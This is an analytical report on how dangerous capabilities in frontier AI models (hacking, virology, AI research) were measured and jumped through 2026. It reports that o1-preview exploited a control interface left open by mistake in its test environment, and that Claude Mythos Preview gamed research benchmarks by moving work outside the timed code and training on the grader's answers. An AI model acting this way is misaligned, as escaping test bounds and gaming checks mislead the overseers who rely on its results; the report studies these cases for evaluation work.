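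Under the updated method, o1 did no better than o1-preview. OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It's unclear how well these scores reflect the o1 that customers received. OpenAI tested what it calls a near-final version, and thezvi argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card's results came from some other version. Either way, the hacking scores show no clear improvement to match o1's gain of 13.9 ECI points.

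Some of o1-preview's new abilities didn't appear in the scores. In one attempt, the system it was supposed to attack failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's test software. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the broken system with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless but also described it as an example of a model gathering resources to reach a goal in an unexpected way.

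The high hacking scores began with deep research, an o-series model built for long research tasks on the web. OpenAI judged it well ahead of o1, though it warned that o1's older scores might be too low. It also gave deep research the company's first Medium rating for cybersecurity. Two months later, o3 raised the professional score on the same set from 47% to 59%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* attributes the improvement over earlier o-series models to better use of tools and of long attempts. Reasoning training therefore seems to have improved hacking only once the models could also act on their reasoning over many rounds.

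Deep research scored higher with web access, solving 91% of the collegiate challenges, but in many attempts it had found published solutions. OpenAI removed those attempts and counted the success rate per attempt. The professional score with browsing then fell from 30% to 18%, and its lead over the version without browsing was within the margin of error.

A high CTF score also didn't mean that a model could carry out a whole attack. OpenAI gave o3 two simulated networks, one of which resembled a small online retailer. o3 couldn't complete either attack unaided or with a rough plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the code. Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator, found a similar limit on its own challenges, where o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

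In biology, the order was different. The virology score rose by 18 points between GPT-4o and o1, roughly doubling the odds, and then stayed about level. Other biology tests moved more slowly. OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Five months later, it applied its High classification to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It explained that each recent gain looked minor alone, but several together could carry a model over the threshold.

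### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio later made its virology questions harder. In the older version, test-takers choose one answer from several. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes as an updated version of the same evaluation, they must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. With four options, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time if exactly one is right, but only about 6% if any combination could be right.

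Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The report puts the full set at 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert a tailored selection of questions, while the models faced the whole set. This should have favored the experts, but they averaged only 22.6%.

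OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card includes SecureBio's results on the VCT and three related tests. One covers dangerous human pathogens, another covers general molecular biology, and the third, World-Class Biology, covers knowledge that only a few scientists have.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 42.0% | 41.4% | – | 22.6% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | – |
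| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | – |

Most of these scores vary by one to three points between runs, so GPT-5 was about level with o3 in measured biological knowledge. Both models scored almost twice as high as the experts on the VCT, so the large gain over human specialists came before GPT-5.

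SecureBio also tested "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI trains to answer even dangerous requests. The helpful-only GPT-5 scored 43% on the human pathogens test, almost 11 points below the ordinary version, and o3 showed a similar gap. A developer that tested just the helpful-only version could therefore underestimate the model it was about to release.

### Time horizons and other developers' models

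METR's January 2026 table gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The rise from GPT-4 to o3 is about five doublings in 25 months, or one every five months. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose by about 0.8 doublings in less than four months, close to the same pace. GPT-5 was an ordinary step forward on METR's mostly software-related tasks, even though its hacking and virology scores had barely changed.

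METR nearly missed the improvement in the o-series because its first test harness showed no jump. With that simple harness, both o1-preview and o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best public model on METR's tasks. After METR adapted the harness, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and matched people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, with causes such as incorrect use of the tools provided.

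Other developers' early reasoning models reached similar levels, though it's harder to tell whether they jumped by similar amounts. METR's table lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, half that of o3, which OpenAI released about two months later. Grok 4's biology scores are close to those of o3 and GPT-5 on most of SecureBio's tests. These comparisons place the models on a common scale, but measuring a jump would also require testing each model's predecessor under the same conditions. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against its own capability levels, with its own questions, so those results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

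OpenAI tested a competitor's model, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with openly available weights. It asked R1 long-form questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release, and used prompts designed to get around its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 could all pull together relevant information at all five stages. However, OpenAI had already noted that its own models were reaching the top of this test's useful range, so the result can show that R1 had the ability but not how much it had improved on earlier models.

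OpenAI also tested how much extra training could improve an open model's biological ability. It used o3 to insert errors into published laboratory protocols, then trained its own gpt-oss model to spot them, along with other tasks. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely published, but lower than o3 on the other biology tests. Reinforcement learning aimed at biology brought the model close to the existing frontier but did not produce another jump.

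### GPT-4.5 as a contrast

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which tests the effect of scaling up pretraining without adding reasoning training. OpenAI gave it much more pretraining than GPT-4o and similar post-training, but did not train it to write long chains of thought. OpenAI (2025) calls it the company's largest language model, but says it is "not a frontier model" and scores below o1 and deep research on most tests of dangerous capability.

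| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, multiple choice | 41% | 56% | 59% | 55% (62% before safety training) |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on laboratory protocols | About 20% | 29% | 33–34% | Above 38% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers on laboratory protocols | About 16% | 18% | About 24% | 28% |
| Collegiate hacking | Earlier version | 16% | Earlier version | 55% |
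| Professional hacking | Earlier version | 2% | Earlier version | 47% |

The approximate figures follow from the differences that OpenAI gives between models.

On the virology questions, GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o, while o1 scored 18 points higher. GPT-4.5 also tied with deep research, at 72%, on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. More pretraining alone could therefore produce most of the gain on these tests, perhaps because they mainly test how much a model knows. On ProtocolQA, where a model has to explain in its own words how to fix a failed procedure, GPT-4.5 gained only about 2 points, compared with o1's 8. Reasoning training seems to contribute more to the biology improvement when the model has to work out the answer than when it can choose from a list.

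The contrast is much clearer in hacking. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and deep research in the same month and ran both on the same repaired set of challenges. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional challenges and deep research solved 47%. On a set of computer tasks related to acquiring resources without human help, GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research scored 78%.

This comparison isn't controlled, because deep research was trained to use tools as well as to reason, and OpenAI has not released a version of either model that differs in only one respect. METR's results also show a smaller advantage for reasoning training. METR ran quick tests on an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 39 for o1. GPT-4.5 therefore covered about 1.7 of the 2.1 doublings between GPT-4o and o1, and the remaining gap is well within the uncertainty.

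The risk ratings follow the same division. OpenAI rated both o1 and GPT-4.5 as Medium in biology, so either way of improving a model could raise it to that level. In cybersecurity, GPT-4.5 stayed at Low while deep research reached Medium. A developer that forecast dangerous capabilities from pretraining alone might have anticipated much of the biology gain but would have badly underestimated the cybersecurity gain.

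### Whether the biology scores carried over to the laboratory

All of these biology tests ask a model questions, but the feared harm requires a person to do physical work. In 2024 OpenAI argued that o1 didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats because it couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent in 2025 found that its mistakes could set someone with a little experience back by months and thousands of dollars, but they worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

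Hong and colleagues tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet only. They registered their plan in advance, used independent judges, and finalized their statistical analysis before learning which group each participant was in. They describe the trial as the largest public randomized trial of its kind.

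The main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole workflow of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that means four people compared with five.

Such small numbers rule out only a large effect. Four successes among about 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 13%. The models available in mid-2025 therefore did not enable even a fifth of novices to complete this work under the trial's conditions. But 13% would be about double the internet group's rate. An 80% chance of detecting such a doubling would have required around 320 people in each group, more than four times the actual number.

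Hong and colleagues also estimated success on a typical single task, where they had more data. Participants with AI models did about 1.4 times as well, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced success. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study than as a finding. If the true figure is near 1.4, the advantage could compound over a workflow of several tasks, but participants completed only nine workflows in total, so the trial could easily have missed that.

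The trial also doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to apply High. OpenAI's definition measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while the trial measured it against the internet of 2025. The definition also concerns people with basic technical training, who may be better than complete novices at noticing when a model is wrong. And OpenAI had applied High as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that novices could succeed.

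The trial does show that benchmark scores don't reliably measure how much a model helps in the laboratory. By mid-2025, leading models scored almost twice as high as experts on virology questions, but novices who used such models still mostly failed. A beginner has to ask the right question, recognize a good answer and carry it out by hand, and a jump in the model's knowledge improves only part of that process.

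### The same measures with 2026 models

Time horizons kept growing. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of 719 minutes, more than three times METR's figure for GPT-5, which came out six months earlier.

The biology tests have changed less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) still includes the virology questions, ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced by August 2025 and built from 52 unpublished protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. GPT-5 beat o3 on TroubleshootingBench by one point. OpenAI no longer lists the long-form weapons questions among its biology tests; models were already scoring near the maximum on them a year earlier. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed a newer model, Beam, among the highest performers on the text-only part of the VCT, and cautioned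 against applying that result to the full version. Such results can show that a model knows more virology than most virologists, which was already true of o3. They are much less useful for predicting whether the next model will enable a novice to complete an experiment, and the only large trial of this used models from mid-2025.

Hacking scores were the first to rise after GPT-5. OpenAI's CTF results went from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. If the two scores came from the same setup, the odds of success rose almost ninefold in three months. Before that, o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had all performed about equally. The newer model's name suggests a minor version specialized for programming. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach its High level in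 cybersecurity, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

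## The jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the steps after it

Before April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average result in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never completed the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Evaluators largely agree that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models, but they disagree about how much better and whether its general ability jumped as well.

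### AISI's cyber ranges

The Last Ones is one of AISI's two cyber ranges. The Decoder describes it as around 20 computers across four connected networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. AISI gave the leading models up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

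| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

Published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier AISI test, gave 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The table uses AISI's own later figure, though the difference hardly affects the comparison.

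Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar results. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint gives about 0.5%. The jump between generations is therefore much better established than the improvement between checkpoints.

Finishing Cooling Tower is some further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, since no other model had finished that range. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI concluded that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release. A developer's test early in training can therefore be out of date by the time the model reaches its first users.

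These results could overstate or understate the danger. The ranges have no active defenders, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. But the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

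AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, for which it estimates a time horizon at 80% reliability. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the newer trend.

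Over the five months from November to April, the horizon would grow to about 1.5 times its length with an eight-month doubling time, and to about 2.1 times with a 4.7-month doubling time. A developer that had planned safeguards around AISI's November estimate would therefore have underestimated ordinary progress, even before counting the extra gain from the two new models.

AISI can't determine how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the token limit. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, AISI has little evidence of where either model's reliability would start to fall. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent a new, faster trend or an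 isolated break from the old one.

### Epoch's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to determine the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can develop an exploit for a software flaw, which is a different skill from finding the flaw.

Epoch measured Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 against a straight line fitted to leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Reasoning models had already arrived by early 2025, so the estimated Mythos jump does not include their earlier gains.

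The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the gap between the models is less certain than their distance above the trend. But even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 3 months ahead of the trend. A developer whose safeguards were nearly ready could probably manage that surprise. At the high end, a developer could lose more than a year of expected preparation time.

Most of the lead came from AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known flaws in real software. SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview successfully attacked every contract in Anthropic's test. Epoch had to leave Mythos Preview's success at Cooling Tower out of the index because AISI hadn't published an average number of steps. That success is one of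 the clearest differences between Mythos Preview and other models.

Several earlier comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because some used the weaker early checkpoint. Likewise, in AISI's results on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos Preview checkpoint but not the newer one.

Other comparisons used tests on which scores were already close to the maximum. Anthropic ran 35 hacking-competition challenges from Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in all ten trials. Only harder benchmarks, like those Epoch added, could show how much further its ability went.

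The size of the jump on CyberGym depends heavily on which score is used for Opus 4.6. Anthropic originally reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, a 2.4-fold increase in the odds of success. Epoch uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview still at 83%, the increase in odds falls to 1.7-fold, and the gap in percentage points shrinks by more than a third.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser started from a much lower baseline, because Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test with 250 trials and removed some of the browser's normal protections. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, but almost every success used the same two flaws, so the results provide far less independent evidence than 250 trials normally would. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview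 still outperformed the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not consistently.

*How good is Mythos?* questions whether the wider set of results shows a clear break, arguing that part of the evidence fits both a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight for exploit development because it includes the harder benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about cyber ability as a whole, and almost no evidence about general capability.

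### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic measured general capability with its own version of the ECI, which combined benchmark scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, with results on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have scores on both the public and internal benchmarks, so Anthropic warns that its numbers are not directly comparable to Epoch's.

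Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic could rule out such compression if general capability had not accelerated at all, but it would need to find the cause of any acceleration.

To check, Anthropic took the Claude models that each set a new high score and chose one as a breakpoint. It fitted one line to the scores before that model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means capability rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic repeated this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

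In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne takes the rates below from Anthropic's chart. The last column is a rough conversion based on the ratio and the models' release dates.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Months from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Implied months ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 6.2 | About 6 |
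| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2.0 | About 6.5 |

The ratios differ by more than a factor of two, but the implied leads are fairly close. In this calculation, progress ran at 4.28 times the old rate for only two months, compared with twice the old rate for more than six months with the Sonnet 4.5 breakpoint. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from spreading one improvement over different lengths of time.

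The highest ratio is also the least reliable. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the later line is drawn through only two models, so its slope depends heavily on when Anthropic announced the second. If Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, the later rate would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio just under 3. All three ratios use Mythos Preview as the final point, so they are not independent findings.

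A simpler measure is the model's distance above the earlier trend line. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about 5 months ahead. This is close to the middle of the range in the table and summarizes the jump better than any of the ratios.

The score is uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. When Anthropic changed the data and the method to test the result, the size of the upward bend varied considerably.

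The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to help him try to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, and got a less impressive result. His conversion would address the worry that Anthropic's internal tests favor its own models. But his chart gives at least one older Claude model a score that doesn't match Epoch's published number, so the conversion is hard to rely on.

AISI's comparison with METR's software tasks also suggests a smaller general jump. Using METR's data since late 2024, AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon doubled every 4.2 months excluding Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months including it. One extra model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, but a very large jump at the end of the series would have shortened the doubling time more than this.

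### Tests of AI research ability

Anthropic ran the same AI research tasks on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The models came out a little over two months apart, so the two consecutive steps can be compared directly.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program that trains a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Speeding up low-level computing code, best result | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental harness) | 399× |
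| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

On four of the six tasks, Opus 4.6 had barely improved on Opus 4.5 or had done slightly worse, and Mythos Preview then made a clear gain. The first two tasks were exceptions. In language-model training, Opus 4.6 doubled its predecessor's speedup, while Mythos Preview raised that speedup by about half. In low-level code, Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 with the standard harness but worse than Opus 4.6 with an experimental one, so the experimental harness had improved the result more than the new generation did.

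Anthropic also had to discard some of the new model's trials for cheating. In the language-model task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the answers the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic had people check the best scores, and without that review, two of the gains could have looked larger than they were.

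An outside evaluator gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main ideas in the human solution, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The evaluator estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those ideas and test them. This is good evidence of better research ability, but the task was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback, so it suited AI models better than most research does.

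### A larger model or a faster trend

Anthropic attributes the bend in its trend to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who reported that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because it wants to keep the advances secret. It gave outside reviewers some more detail.

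Its other arguments concern whether AI could have caused the acceleration. The rise in capability up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. In the first weeks of internal use, employees credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a human's plan.

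Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculates that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It believes a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fourfold speedup of research labor would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. By his estimate, Anthropic is already close to the twofold threshold, which the company considers far off. The fourfold figure comes from an informal poll, so neither calculation has a firm basis.

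The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, instead attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, and cites Claude Opus 4.7 as evidence. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, yet Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend line. That puts it less than a month ahead of the trend, compared with about five months for Mythos Preview. On Epoch's public index, Opus 4.7 scored 157, 1 point more than Opus 4.6, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*. A trend of 15 points a year would have added almost 3 points in the ten weeks between the two releases.

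This is what one would expect if Anthropic had added a larger class of model while its Opus models kept improving at the usual rate. It is also consistent with Anthropic's account, because training a much larger model may require research advances. Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about AI-driven acceleration, because Anthropic had presumably done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could contribute much.

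Later models provide a better test of whether Mythos Preview marked a one-time rise in level or the start of permanently faster progress. After a one-time rise, its successors should improve at roughly the old rate from a higher starting point. If progress had become permanently faster, the distance from the old trend should keep growing. Over the two months to the next Mythos model, the three later rates in the table would add between 5 and 12 points, while the old rate would add less than 3.

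Neither of the next two Opus models set a new high. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general release based on the second Mythos model. These results fit the size explanation, but smaller models might also trail a larger one if progress had sped up for both.

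The second Mythos model is more informative. Anthropic found that the model's AI research abilities were on the expected trendline and well below those of human engineers. Anthropic doesn't specify in its summary whether that trendline is the old one or a steeper one that includes Mythos Preview, but it would probably have described another jump of the same size differently. So far, the evidence favors a one-time rise of about five months in general capability over a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Since Anthropic hasn't disclosed what changed, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from the model's size.

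The cause of the jump matters for safeguards because a developer cannot reliably predict when progress will accelerate, but it knows before training begins that it is about to build a much larger model. If size was the main cause, Anthropic could have expected Mythos Preview to land above its usual trend line and allowed for a jump.

### Mythos 5

Anthropic released the second Mythos model on June 9, 2026, in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and extra safeguards, is for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 in exploit development and similar skills, but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

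Anthropic gave results for all three models on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which measures how often a model completes an entire multistage operation. Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. The odds of success about doubled from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, then rose by a factor of 1.4 from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, so the second Mythos model was a smaller step in cyber ability than the first.

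An evaluator who tested only Fable 5 would have missed both steps. When Fable 5's safeguards detect hacking, they pass the request to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs much like that older model on cyber tests. These scores measure what the public can use, but not what an intruder could do with stolen weights.

Anthropic was less certain about biology. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but considered this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore improve only modestly in one domain while covering most of the remaining distance to a threshold in another.

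### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, made a larger jump in cyber capability over GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Irregular, a security company, tested both models for OpenAI. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or prepare a route for the model, so the model may have to find a previously unknown vulnerability to succeed.

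Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times Sol's. With this many challenges, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
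| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular assigned the FrontierCyber difficulty levels by prediction, and they don't closely match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the total is more meaningful than the progress from one level to the next. But the Elite challenges still separate what Astra can do from what the test's designers consider the hardest work.

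Some of the short tasks have the same problem that obscured the Mythos jump. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on network attacks, so Astra could gain at most 6 points. On evasion, both models failed almost half the time, so Astra had plenty of room to improve but barely did, despite its large overall gain in cyber ability.

CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison between companies, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch in June that different developers' results were comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below Mythos Preview, and Astra scored well above Mythos 5. Astra's odds of success were almost four times those of GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2.5 times those of Mythos 5. By these figures, the step to Astra looks larger than the step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Comparing the step to Astra with the original Mythos jump would require a score for Opus 4.6.

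Irregular tested Astra on ten scenarios, so improvement on one can raise the average score by at most ten points. The 7.5-point difference between the two Mythos models could come from better performance on one scenario, but Astra's 32-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol requires improvement on at least four. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

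OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement, and Astra might have seen the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, all made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it could not have memorized from published reports. OpenAI ran Astra under the Daybreak Blue access program, so the results don't describe the version that ordinary customers use.

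Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt in a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a secondhand report, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, which was still below Astra's score after one attempt. This is a third kind of test on which Astra was far ahead.

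These comparisons show a large step from Astra's predecessor, but not how many months ahead of the trend Astra arrived. To calculate that, a developer would need scores for several older models on the same tests, and FrontierCyber's published results cover only two.

The evidence is also divided on well-defended systems, which matter most for OpenAI's Critical threshold. Irregular did not see Astra successfully attack any fully hardened target. But in expert-led assessments that noze describes, Astra without its production safeguards could use unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and to gain greater control of hardened operating systems. Both findings can be true if the experts supplied guidance that Irregular's tests did not, or if they defined a hardened target differently. Evaluators who each relied on a different finding could reach opposite conclusions about how close Astra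 was to the Critical threshold.

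## When one risk domain moves ahead of the rest

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, although the evidence on hardened targets was mixed. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Cybersecurity reached High about seven months after biology, and Critical about seven months after that.

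Safety frameworks allow for uneven progress across domains by setting separate thresholds for each one. A developer can still miss a dangerous advance if it has no threshold for the domain where the advance occurs, or if it tests that domain only after a general improvement in capabilities.

### The levels that recent models reached

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
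|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | Critical | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | CB-1, not CB-2 | No threshold in Anthropic's policy | Below threshold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | CB-1, not CB-2 | No threshold in Anthropic's policy | Below threshold: no sustained doubling of the pace of progress |
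| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below Google DeepMind's first level | Below the first level | Below the first level |

A dash means only that the row gives no level, not that the model is harmless in that domain. Gemini 3 Pro is older than the other models, so its row describes Google's position in late 2025.

Anthropic's models are capable at hacking, even though the table shows no cyber level for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attempts (68%) on Irregular's CyScenarioBench with Anthropic's safeguards set to the level for approved attack testers. Astra scored 59% on the same benchmark. CyScenarioBench has only ten challenges, so Opus 5.5's nine-point lead could come from a single challenge.

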